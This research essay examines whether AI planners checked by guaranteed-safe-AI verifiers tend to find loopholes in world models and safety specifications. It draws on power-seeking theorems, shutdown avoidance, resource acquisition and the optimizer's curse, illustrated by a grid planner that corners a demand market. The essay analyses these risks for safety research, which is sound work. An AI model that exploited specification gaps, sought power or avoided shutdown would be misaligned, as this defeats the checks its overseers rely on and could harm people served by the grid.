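# Do Instrumental Incentives Push AI Plans Toward Loopholes in Safety Specifications?

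## What is a plan checked against, and when are errors hit at random?

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for making AI systems safe by mathematical proof. The AI system proposes a plan rather than acting on the world directly, and the plan goes ahead only if a separate procedure can show that its consequences stay within limits that people have written down. The name and general scheme come from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper whose seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

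The paper first criticizes how companies test AI models before release. They put sets of questions to a model or have skilled people try to make it misbehave. Such tests can find failures but cannot show that none remain. In the paper's example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. A proof can cover every case, but only within the mathematical model it is about. One argument against relying on such proofs builds on this limit, and holds that a capable AI may tend to pick the very plans for which the mathematical model or the written limits are wrong.

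### World model, safety specification, verifier

One of the scheme's three parts is the *world model*, a mathematical description of how actions change the world. Dalrymple and colleagues formally define it as a function that takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set rather than a single distribution because the modellers may not know some of the odds, such as how likely a person is to respond to a price in a given way. The model can then list the possible responses without assigning them probabilities, and a proof has to hold for each one. World models vary in quality, from a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, through models that human experts have audited, to models that someone has proved to be faithful abstractions of physical law.

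The *safety specification* is the written condition that a plan's predicted effects must satisfy. Formally, it assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of a world model and a policy (a rule for choosing actions). The number is deliberately capped so that a system can satisfy the specification completely, which relieves the pressure to keep optimising against it. That pressure can still come from the system's other goals.

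The *verifier* computes the number or bounds it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and say that strong guarantees need one of the top three levels. At level 9, the verifier gives an upper bound on the probability of failure, relative to the world model. Finding a proof may take a very capable AI, but nobody has to trust that AI, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check the proof.

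### From gatekeepers to verification tools

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, has backed the idea with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme. In the programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", a safeguard built with the help of frontier AI that lets an autonomous system operate in the real world only with a checked proof of safety. He hoped that if such safeguards could make powerful AI safe to use within fifteen years, and deliver more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime, the main players might find it in their interest to use frontier AI only in this form.

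ARIA changed course in November 2025, when it stopped the selection for an £18 million award in machine learning. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and that he now thought many of the abilities the programme needed would arrive without its money. The agency then dropped a planned funding call for applications in physical infrastructure. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, fast progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might stay out of open circulation.

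Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote the second version of the thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she says the thesis changed because AI has advanced faster than the first version predicted and because timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now builds open-source tools that fleets of AI agents can use to produce models, specifications and proofs. Its first application is cybersecurity, where ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million.

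Neither of Ammann's reasons concerns the accuracy of world models or specifications, so the change of course doesn't settle how accurate they are. If anything, their accuracy becomes more important, because Ammann expects that as proofs become easy to produce, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. She wants people to audit both carefully. Her list of possible later applications still includes running electricity grids.

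### One schedule for a power grid

Grid operators have to match supply to demand from minute to minute, which costs more than £3 billion a year in Britain, according to *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025). They keep spare power stations running at part load in case of surprises, and they waste renewable energy because they cannot tell how close they are to a blackout. AI could balance the grid better, but operators have been slow to use it. According to the University of Oxford's ARIA-funded *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding*, the industry has not used one promising method for coordinating car chargers, heat pumps and home batteries because the method lacks safety guarantees.

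Suppose an AI, the *planner*, draws up tomorrow's schedule for which power stations run, when batteries charge, and how much reserve power is kept available. It looks for the cheapest schedule it can find. Engineers have already written a world model, with equations for power flow, probabilities for wind and demand, failure rates for transformers, and a range of possible customer behaviour. They have also turned their safety requirements into formulas. Dalrymple's examples of such requirements are "never let voltage drop below X level" and "always maintain Y minutes of backup power".

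The planner submits its schedule with a proof that, in the world model, the probability of breaking either rule stays below an agreed limit. One sample specification in the Dalrymple thesis sets the limit at one in 10,000 for harm to anyone who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing. A separate program checks the proof. If the proof fails, the planner can try again, and it may receive a counterexample that describes conditions under which the schedule breaks a rule. If the proof holds, the schedule runs while a monitor compares grid measurements with the model's assumptions. A simpler backup controller takes over if the two diverge.

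In other versions of the scheme, engineers verify a controller once, before deployment, instead of checking each schedule. Either way, nobody has checked the proof against the future grid. Dalrymple says the guarantee holds so long as the system runs in a context consistent with the mathematical model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the approach, concedes this point but argues that a cautious enough model can still support useful guarantees.

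### Model error and missing harms

Some notation makes the gap between model and world easier to discuss. For a plan x:

- U(x) is the plan's score on the planner's objective. In the grid example it is the money saved.
- p̂(x) is the predicted probability that the plan violates the safety specification. Where the verifier only gives an upper bound, p̂(x) stands for that bound.
- p(x) is the true probability that the plan violates the specification.
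- e(x) = p(x) − p̂(x) is the *model error*.

A plan passes if its estimated risk, p̂(x), is below the limit. When the error is negative, the model overestimates the risk and at worst rejects a good plan. Positive errors are dangerous because they can let an unsafe plan pass.

A plan can also pass and do harm with no model error at all. The model predicts its effects correctly, and the specification fails to name one of them as harmful. Let h(x) be the true probability of the harm that the specification's authors meant to exclude. The *specification gap* is then g(x) = h(x) − p(x), and the whole account reads

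h(x) = p̂(x) + e(x) + g(x).

A *loophole* is a plan that passes the check but would cause such harm, whether through e or through g.

The blackout of 28 April 2025 in continental Spain and Portugal involved no AI, but it contained faults of both kinds. In ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, the investigating panel finds that voltage climbed too high and generators disconnected in a cascade, and calls it the first blackout of its kind. Automatic load shedding activated but could not stop the blackout. Many of the settings at which generators disconnect either diverged from the official requirements or did not suit the needs of the system. An engineer who modelled every generator as following the rules could therefore have predicted that some would stay connected when they would trip, which is a model error.

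The rules required conventional power stations to keep their reactive power (the part of alternating current through which operators control voltage) in line with a reference value at least 75% of the time, but did not cover how a station must react while voltage is changing. A station could therefore comply and still give little help in the critical seconds.

The two faults also interact. Dalrymple's sample rule sets a minimum voltage, so a schedule that lets voltage climb satisfies it until the collapse. The verifier would still reject the schedule if the world model included how high voltage leads to disconnections and then a blackout, because a blackout takes the voltage below the minimum. Without that chain in the model, the schedule passes. Dalrymple offered the rule to general readers as an illustration, months before the panel reported. A working specification would surely set a maximum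 as well, though someone has to think to include it.

### The random-hit assumption

How much such faults matter depends on how the planner chooses among the plans that pass the check. Suppose one in 100,000 of these plans is a loophole. Under the *random-hit assumption*, the planner's choice has nothing to do with where the errors lie, so each choice has a one in 100,000 chance of being a loophole. An operator who runs one schedule a day would then have about a 3.6% chance of meeting at least one loophole in ten years. The expected harm of each choice equals the average harm over all passing plans.

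The assumption does not require the planner to choose at random. Let w(x) say how many times likelier the planner is to choose plan x than a blind draw would be, so that w averages 1 over blind draws. Then

expected error of the chosen plan = average error + covariance of w and e,

and the same holds with g in place of e. The planner may search as hard as it likes. As long as the features that earn a plan a high score have no connection with the features that make the model wrong about it, the covariance is zero and the average is all that an operator needs to know. If the planner's favourites tend to be plans with large errors, the covariance is positive. In the worst case it turns a risk of one in 100,000 into a certainty.

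Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the probability that a plan meets its specification in reality. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the plan provably meets the specification over n steps within the model, that probability is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a day of 48 half-hour steps and an ε of one in 100,000, this comes to 99.95%. The formula is correct for any planner, provided that ε holds in the situations the chosen plan leads to. But an engineer who estimates ε by comparing the model's predictions with past operation gets an average over the situations that past operators met. If the new plan leads to situations where the model fails once in a hundred steps, the formula gives 62%.

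The authors call this a very simple example, and elsewhere in the paper they do not rely on errors being hit at random. They warn that an easily measured stand-in for harm may track harm well in normal conditions but stop tracking it once a system optimises for the stand-in (Goodhart's law). A specification may therefore have to be highly accurate when the planner is strong. Under their definition, the world model should also, where feasible, allow for every outcome that can really occur (a *sound overapproximation*). With such a model and a correct verifier, there would be no positive model errors for any planner to hit, although specification gaps could remain.

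### The argument in four premises

The argument against relying on the check denies that hits are random. It runs as follows.

1. Almost any objective favours *far-reaching plans*: plans that work by gaining resources or influence, or by producing large or unusual effects. (The thesis that a few means serve very many goals goes by the name of *instrumental convergence*.)
2. Among the plans that pass the check, far-reaching plans score highest on U.
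3. World models and safety specifications are least accurate for far-reaching plans.
4. The planner searches hard enough to find the highest-scoring plans.

Conclusion: the planner hits errors far more often than the average error rate would suggest.

On the grid, a modest schedule might shift the charging of some batteries by an hour, with effects like those seen on thousands of past days. A far-reaching schedule might save much more by buying up flexible demand until the operator can set prices across a whole region. Its effects depend on traders, customers and regulators, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone can model human behaviour both accurately and in a form that people can read. The specification also covers this case poorly, since its rules about voltage and backup power do not mention market power.

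The argument depends on every premise. If far-reaching schedules saved money but no more than modest ones, a hard search would not particularly tend to end with them. If the engineers' model were as accurate about regional markets as about batteries, buying up demand would carry no extra risk of error. A planner that compared a few dozen schedules and took the best might never come across a far-reaching one.

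The conclusion is also comparative. If a planner hits errors a thousand times more often than a blind draw, a rate of one in 10,000 becomes one in ten, which no grid operator would accept, while a rate of one in a billion becomes one in a million. So all four premises could be true and a particular check could still be good enough, if its errors were rare enough to begin with.

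## Why would almost any goal favour resources and influence?

The first premise is older than guaranteed safe AI. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would by default have reasons to preserve themselves, keep their goals unchanged and acquire resources. Even a system that valued only making paperclips would have these reasons, because it would make fewer paperclips if someone switched it off, gave it another goal or cut off its steel. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) compares this kind of prediction to a weaker player's confidence that a strong chess program will win, even though the player cannot foresee its moves.

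The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its usual form in *The superintelligent will*. Thorstad (2026) quotes and criticises his statement of it in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Bostrom holds that, for very many goals and in most circumstances, certain means would make an agent more likely to succeed, and infers that these means are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". His list includes self-preservation, goal preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. Philosophers dispute parts of this list. For example, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Resources and influence matter most for a planner that draws up schedules, because a schedule can include steps that gain them.

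A causal diagram makes the idea of an instrumental incentive exact. Its arrows run from each quantity to every quantity it directly affects, and it marks the planner's decision and utility (its score on the objective). In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues (2021) say that a planner has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if it could change its expected utility by using its decision to change that variable alone, with the decision's other effects held fixed. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the utility.

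In the grid example, a path runs from the schedule through the operator's share of flexible demand to the money saved, so the planner may have an incentive to control that share. Another path runs from the schedule to the air quality near a power station. If air quality does not in turn affect the money saved, the planner has no incentive to control it and can harm it only as a side effect. The diagram does not show how strong an incentive is. The first premise is that, for almost any objective, some path runs through resources or influence, and that using this path helps achieve the objective.

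### Three chances in four

Suppose an agent can either commit now to outcome A, or wait and choose later between B, C and D. Its goal gives each outcome a number, drawn at random by a method that favours no outcome over another. Ties aside, each outcome has a one in four chance of getting the highest number. Waiting is best if that outcome is B, C or D, so we can tell without knowing the content of the goal that waiting has a three in four chance of being best.

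The figure is sensitive to the details. Suppose the four numbers are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If waiting lowers the score by a quarter of a point, it is best only about half the time. Even without that reduction, waiting is better only half the time if the agent gets B, C or D at random instead of choosing, or if B, C and D are so alike that any goal gives all three the same number.

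Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, generalise the case to *Markov decision processes*, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states, collects a reward in each and counts later rewards at a discount. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s, and γ is the discount factor, which lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for a more patient agent. V*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can collect from s onwards, and E averages over goals. Power is roughly how well an agent can do from a state, averaged over its possible goals. If rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a state without exits has a power of 1/2. If the agent can pick the better of two states and stay there, its power is 2/3, and with three states it is 3/4.

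Their theorems do not need random goals. They start from any one goal and consider every way of rearranging its rewards. For example, if a goal gives A, B, C and D the rewards 10, 5, 3 and 0, there are 24 ways to assign those four numbers. A gets the 10 in six of them, and B, C or D gets it in the other 18. More generally, suppose that the futures open after one action contain a relabelled copy of the futures open after another, and that the agent can reach each group of states only through the corresponding action. Then at least as many permutations make the first action optimal as make the second optimal. The proof swaps the rewards of matching states, which turns every goal that favours the action with fewer options into one that favours the other action, and no two goals turn into the same one.

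The best-known application is shutdown, which these models usually represent as a single state without exits. A running agent has many states in which it could settle, so an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future avoids shutdown under most permutations of any goal. In Pac-Man, most reward functions make it best to avoid the ghost, although few resemble the game's score.

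These results hold for optimal agents in finite, fully observable environments. The count also gives every permutation equal weight, although the paper notes that some may be more likely than others in practice. The theorems are about keeping options open. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and the first premise depends most on that conjecture.

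### Agents that fall short of optimal

Real planners are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. Suppose a decision procedure has a setting, such as a reward function, that affects which outcome it brings about. The procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging the values in the setting turns every setting that favours the first set into one that favours the second. If n rearrangements do this, and no two ever produce the same setting, then at least n times as many permutations of any setting favour the second set as favour the first. In the small case n is 3, which again gives three in four.

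The condition covers procedures that maximise expected utility, procedures that minimise it, and a simple learner that tries several actions and then repeats the one that gave the highest reward. It even covers a procedure that ignores its setting and picks an outcome at random, because the outcome falls in the larger set more often. It excludes a procedure that always produces the same outcome.

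Which option most goals favour depends on whether the goals concern actions or outcomes. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts on a platform with five possible actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. If the reward depends only on the first action, four times as many reward assignments favour one of the other actions as favour climbing down. But if the reward depends on where the player ends up, and the player dies unless it climbs down, most reward functions favour climbing down. A planner's objective usually concerns outcomes, such as the cost of running the grid, so the second count is the relevant one.

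The procedure must also be able to find those outcomes. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never gets out of the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so rewarding it for things outside that room cannot lead it there. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores far better, and Turner and Tadepalli think it is probably retargetable across the whole level. They speculate that more capable algorithms are in general more retargetable. A planner that accepts any objective an operator writes down is retargetable almost by design, at least among the plans it can find. Turner and Tadepalli do not see how to extend the result to partially observed environments with infinitely many states, and a power grid with its customers is roughly such an environment.

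### Resources that pay for themselves

Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask when resources help an agent with a particular goal. This question applies more directly than counting goals does to a planner whose objective the operator has already fixed. Their model divides the universe into regions. The agent's actions in each region may use up resources, return them or yield new ones, and it can use what it gains in one region anywhere else. Its utility is the sum of separate utilities for the final state of each region. Having more resources never hurts the agent, since it can always leave them unused.

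Their central notion is the *cheap lunch*, a course of action within one region that has no lasting cost in resources and at some point yields new ones. Building solar panels takes energy, for example, but the panels later pay it back. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, restates the three theorems that follow:

- If the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there is compatible with an optimal plan for the other regions, adding the lunch to that plan is also optimal.
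- If the lunch would also raise utility elsewhere, above the best that the agent can do without taking new resources from the region, every optimal plan takes such resources.
- If the agent does care about the region, but its best and worst states differ in utility by at most c, the same holds once the gain elsewhere exceeds c.

The second theorem fits the grid quite well. An objective that counts only the money saved gives no weight to the condition of the regional market for flexible demand. If buying up demand makes a schedule cheaper overall, including the cost of the purchases, than any schedule without them, then every cheapest schedule takes something from that market. By the third theorem, an operator who values an undisturbed market at £1 million prevents this only if the extra saving is no more than £1 million.

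None of the theorems shows that such an opportunity exists. The model also makes one easier to exploit than it would be in reality, because events in one region can affect another only through the agent's stock of resources. For example, a regulator in the capital could not respond to purchases in the provinces. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that independent regions are not entirely realistic. Their model does allow for cooperation, with an agent trading for as long as that yields more than taking.

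Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a related result without dividing up the world. An agent's position determines which *lotteries*, or probability distributions over final outcomes, it can bring about by some strategy. Tarsney draws goals at random in a way that favours no outcome and rules out no type of goal, except that the agent must care about something. If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus others, an agent with a randomly drawn goal is more likely than not to choose the first.

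If the smaller set lies inside the larger one without touching its edge, the agent chooses the larger set with probability 1. Whatever the best lottery in the smaller set is, the larger set contains a similar one with slightly more probability on a better outcome and slightly less on a worse one. An agent would even accept some loss or risk to gain this kind of power. Money, energy and computing power come close to providing it, because having more of them raises the chance of success at most tasks, although Tarsney admits that "any task" involves quite a bit of idealisation. Free information never reduces the set of lotteries, because the agent can ignore what it learns.

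### From useful to pursued

Bostrom infers what an agent will do from what would help it. Thorstad separates three claims that Bostrom's thesis and the arguments built on it tend to conflate. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* is the claim that they would do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

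Gallow makes a similar point about costs in *Instrumental Divergence*. A billion dollars would help with many of Gallow's aims, but trying to earn it would take a great deal of time and probably fail. An AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would defeat its purpose by stopping to gather resources. Some reply that acquiring resources would cost a very capable system little. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent does not want, so the reply already assumes something about the system's desires. Sharadin adds in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it is to promote a goal.

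A planner is more likely than a person to pursue something because it is useful. Thorstad's values include scruples about bank robbery, but a planner that ranks schedules only by money saved has no such scruples to weigh against a saving. Any restraint has to come from the safety specification, whose gaps are part of the problem, or from the planner's training. A planner built on a language model may already have some restraint. Thorstad reports that GPT-4o, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, though one answer in a chat is weak evidence of how such a model would search for plans. The costs Gallow describes still apply, since money spent on buying up demand counts against the saving.

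The third claim is much stronger than the second. Thorstad objects that the permutation theorems support conclusions about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but that nobody has shown how these lead to the disempowerment of humanity. An agent with more power in Turner's sense can better achieve its goals, but those goals might be to save the whales. Tarsney agrees that one agent can gain power, in his own sense of the word, without anyone else losing it. For example, if several friends order a pizza together and each would accept any topping another suggested, every one of them can bring about any order. Tarsney expects conflict once agents want different things and will not defer to one another, but he leaves the formal question open.

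### Goals drawn at random and goals chosen on purpose

A second problem with permutation arguments is that an AI's objective is not chosen at random. Thorstad gives the example of a man who can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. He would rob her if the values were swapped, but that does not show he could easily have become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of permutations that favour a crime, but does not make him more likely to commit one. An agent acts on its own values, so the permutations matter only if its training could easily have produced them.

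Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that does not reward harmful ways of gaining power. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of actual AI systems will be close to random. He adds that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be worrying enough.

Thorstad also shows that the argument depends heavily on how outcomes are divided up. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If the network is large enough, Turner's theorem implies that most permutations of any goal favour entering it. Anyone who accepts this conclusion has an easy way to make AI systems harmless. One could reject it because an agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally,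 as in the case where B, C and D are too alike to count as three outcomes. But that means giving up the counting argument that made shutdown look unattractive.

This is a serious objection to any conclusion drawn from numbers of states alone. It has less force against the results about resources, because dividing one state into a thousand neither creates nor removes a cheap lunch. Those results also apply to whatever goal a system has, as long as the conditions hold, so they don't depend on how easily it could have ended up with different goals.

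### Chance, trade-offs and near-absolute power

Gallow accepts random goals for the sake of argument and still finds much less convergence than Bostrom does. Gallow considers a rational agent that weighs each possible outcome by its probability. The agent's desires come from a distribution that gives every outcome the same average value and is symmetric around that average, and how much the agent likes one outcome is independent of how much it likes the others. In a one-off choice between any two acts, the agent is then exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second.

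Both this and the three-in-four figure are correct, because an act in Gallow's one-off choices has a fixed set of probabilities, whereas waiting in the small case leads to a further choice. The agent's complete plans in that case are A, wait-then-B, wait-then-C and wait-then-D. It is equally likely to prefer any of the four, and three of them begin with waiting. Accordingly, Gallow does find a bias towards acts that leave more choices for later. Gallow also finds biases towards preserving one's desires and towards acts that leave less to chance, but none towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources as such.

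The bias against chance matters directly for far-reaching plans. Averaging over many outcomes evens out an agent's likes and dislikes, so an uncertain act is less likely than a predictable one to be the best or the worst available. If desires are normally distributed, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared outcome probabilities. That square root is 1 for an act with one certain outcome and 1/2 for an act with four equally likely outcomes. The effect is modest. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the one that leaves least to chance is best 38% of the time, and the one that leaves most to chance is best 29% of the time. Under the broader assumptions, each of three acts has at least a 25% chance of being best.

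The outcome of buying up flexible demand across a region depends a good deal on chance. A randomly drawn goal would therefore be somewhat less likely to rank such a schedule first than a schedule with predictable effects. The assumption that outcomes' values are independent is doubtful, because similar outcomes usually have similar value, and correlated values could make the bias larger or smaller. But the result gives no reason to think that uncertainty should help a far-reaching plan.

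Tarsney finds a different limit. Most real choices give up some possibilities in order to gain others, so neither set of lotteries contains the other. He proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can then predict what a random agent will do. With four outcomes, his proof compares two positions:

- In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome and gets one of the other three by lot.
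- In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to a half, and each of the others has a probability of one sixth.

An agent that finds three outcomes perfect and one worthless (scored 1 and 0) can expect 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and three worthless can expect 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. Which position is more powerful therefore depends on how easy the agent is to please, and we can't tell that without knowing its goals. If the objective is only to avoid a blackout, the power to prevent the worst outcome matters more, but if it rewards an exceptionally cheap day, the power to bring about the best outcome does.

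These trade-offs matter less when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would attract most agents that maximise expected utility, unless they already expect to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to seek it. Tarsney thinks the thesis may have relatively little predictive power in a world of many strong actors, where a bid for power is risky and rules out other good options. A grid planner operates in such a world. It might still gain near-complete control over local prices, and if its objective is purely financial, this could be most of the control that matters.

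### What the loophole argument needs

Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an encyclopedia article, calls a class of policies a convergent strategy if the best policies for most simply described goals fall within it. Both this definition and the loophole argument depend only on how policies score. A planner can return a schedule that corners a market because it is the cheapest, without any standing aim of gaining influence. The harm may be a regional blackout, far short of the disempowerment of humanity. Thorstad's objections to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit therefore mostly do not apply to the loophole argument.

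The argument needs a tilt of the right kind, and the counting theorems do not supply it. They show that the larger set of outcomes usually contains the best one. But the random-hit assumption compares the planner with a random draw from the plans that pass the check, and a random draw also lands in the larger set more often. In the small case, a planner with a randomly drawn goal ends up at B, C or D three times in four, and so does someone who picks one of the four complete plans at random. Averaged over goals, the planner favours no plan over any other, so the weight w(x) is 1 for every plan and its covariance with the model error is zero, however many of the plans behind the waiting option are loopholes. If many plans are far-reaching, the average error already includes them.

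The covariance would be positive if far-reaching plans tended to score higher than their number alone would suggest, and if errors were larger where those plans fall. The results about resources can establish the higher scores. Suppose that for every modest schedule there is another that does everything the modest one does and also gains resources that lower its total cost. Then the highest-scoring schedule is far-reaching even if only one schedule in a million is. This requires that the planner can consider plans that gain the resources, that gaining them costs less than they save, and that the objective still rewards the extra saving, which a bounded objective might not do. Under these conditions the first premise is well supported for resources and influence. "Almost any objective" overstates it, because the conditions will hold only for some objectives and situations.

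The premise also mentions large or unusual effects. Large effects follow to some extent from resources, since an agent gathers resources in order to use them. There is much less support for unusual effects. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate their theorems with a universe made of bits, in which the agent gains energy by scrambling bits in one region and uses it to set bits to 1 in regions that it values more. The agent alters the region where humans live, whatever weight it gives that region, and they conclude that it drives the universe to "an extreme of configuration space". Thorstad replies that several claims in the same passage go beyond what they have proved. The extreme result comes from the objective they chose, which is better satisfied by every additional 1, whereas an agent that valued an even mixture of bits would produce one.

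Even if most goals have an unusual favourite because unusual outcomes vastly outnumber ordinary ones, a blind draw would pick unusual outcomes just as often. Dreamland also shows how easily the count changes with the way outcomes are divided. Gallow's bias even works against unusual plans when the world model is well calibrated. Such a model spreads its probabilities widely over the results of a plan unlike any on record, which makes that plan a less likely favourite for a goal drawn at random. An overconfident model removes this handicap because it predicts the unusual plan's results as definitely as those of an ordinary one.

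## Why would the best-scoring plans fall where the checks are weakest?

Only if high-scoring plans also tend to contain large errors will a planner run into more loopholes than it would by choosing plans at random. Selection alone can cause this, because the best-looking of many uncertain options tends to look better than it is. High scores and large errors can also share a cause, since what makes a far-reaching plan valuable to the planner may also make its effects hard to predict or to cover with rules.

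### The optimizer's curse

Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and someone estimates each with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. Each estimate is right on average. But the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a person who always picks the option with the highest estimate gets, on average, 0.85 less than expected. James Smith and Robert Winkler gave this example in a 2006 paper and called the disappointment the *optimizer's curse*. *Optimizer's curse*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the example in full. The average disappointment grows with the number of options, to about 2.5 for 100 worthless options and 4.9 for a million.

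The optimizer's curse weakens as the options' true values get further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) recalculated the disappointment for different gaps in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. When the true values are one standard deviation of the error apart, the disappointment is 0.54, more than twice the figure they first published, and the chance of picking the truly best option is 73%. When they are three standard deviations apart, the disappointment falls to 0.07 and the chance rises to 98%.

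The curse gets much worse when some estimates are noisier than others. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* considers ten options. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five would each lose $20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Someone who takes the option with the highest estimate picks a bad one about 90% of the time, because the highest of the five noisy estimates usually exceeds all the precise ones. The winning estimate averages about $99, but the average result is a loss of $17. Choosing at random would lose only $5 on average.

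The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term *Goodhart's curse* for the same effect in a system that optimises an imperfect measure of what people want. The harder the system optimises, the more it tends to choose options whose measured value most exceeds their real value.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to discount each estimate according to its uncertainty. Suppose the person choosing knows that options of this kind are usually worth something near zero, with a standard deviation of $20. By Bayes' rule, an estimate with a typical error of $100 is then cut to about 4% of its original value, and one with a typical error of $2 to 99%. The person now picks a bad option only about 0.3% of the time. But if the person wrongly believes the estimates with a $100 error have a typical error of $10, those estimates are cut only to 80%, and the person picks a bad option 89% of the time, almost as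 often as with no remedy. Arbital warns that a wide search will tend to find any flaw in the assumed uncertainties too.

### From wrong scores to unsafe plans

These are errors in the score itself. A planner maximises its score U, not the estimated risk p̂, so selection can favour plans that benefit from an error in the safety check only if that error is related to the score. This can happen, for example, when the same world model is used to compute both U and p̂. If the model overstates how much current a line can carry, a schedule that relies on the line looks both cheaper and safer than it is.

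Another reason is that safety usually costs money. Suppose that every safe schedule for tomorrow costs at least £8 million, and that 10,000 unsafe ones cost about £7 million because they hold too little power in reserve. A check that catches 99.9% of the unsafe schedules lets ten through. Those ten are cheaper than every safe schedule, so a planner that picks the cheapest of all the schedules that pass will choose one of them. Adding a million safe schedules at £8 million or more would lower the check's average error rate but wouldn't change the planner's choice.

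It is hard to build a world model without errors that plan selection could exploit. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy strictly above another when the true order is the reverse. If policies may change over time in any way, every model that ranks policies at all is exploitable unless it reproduces the true ranking exactly. The theorem guarantees only that at least one pair of policies is in the wrong order. It doesn't show that such a pair includes the top-ranked policy, or that the error is large.

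More search can produce worse plans. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tested planners that use learned models to predict the features of future camera images. In seven of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan in the same search had solved.

### Why far-reaching plans are hard to predict

Selecting the best-scoring plans also selects for scoring errors, wherever they occur. According to the loophole argument, many of these errors occur in far-reaching plans, because such plans go beyond the conditions for which there are data, run for longer, and provoke reactions from people.

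In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call leaving the data *extremal Goodhart*, the form of Goodhart's law in which a measure stops tracking the goal at the measure's extreme values. The cause is often an overly simple model. Suppose that shifting x% of evening demand really lowers the peak price by 2x − 0.05x² pounds. Engineers who have seen only shifts of 1% or 2% would probably fit a straight line of £2 for each 1%, which would be wrong by about 5% at most within their data. For a 20% shift, the line predicts a fall of £40, but the real fall is £20. For a 40% shift, it predicts a fall of £80, but the price does not fall at all.

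Sometimes the underlying process changes as well. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed, whose relation to height changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. The Iberian grid crossed such a boundary in April 2025, when the rising voltage began to disconnect generators.

More generally, the best scores are likely to fall outside the data because a schedule that saves far more than any past schedule must differ from all of them in some way. But the difference may be harmless. If the new schedule only combines familiar steps whose effects add up, a model built on past data will still predict its results well.

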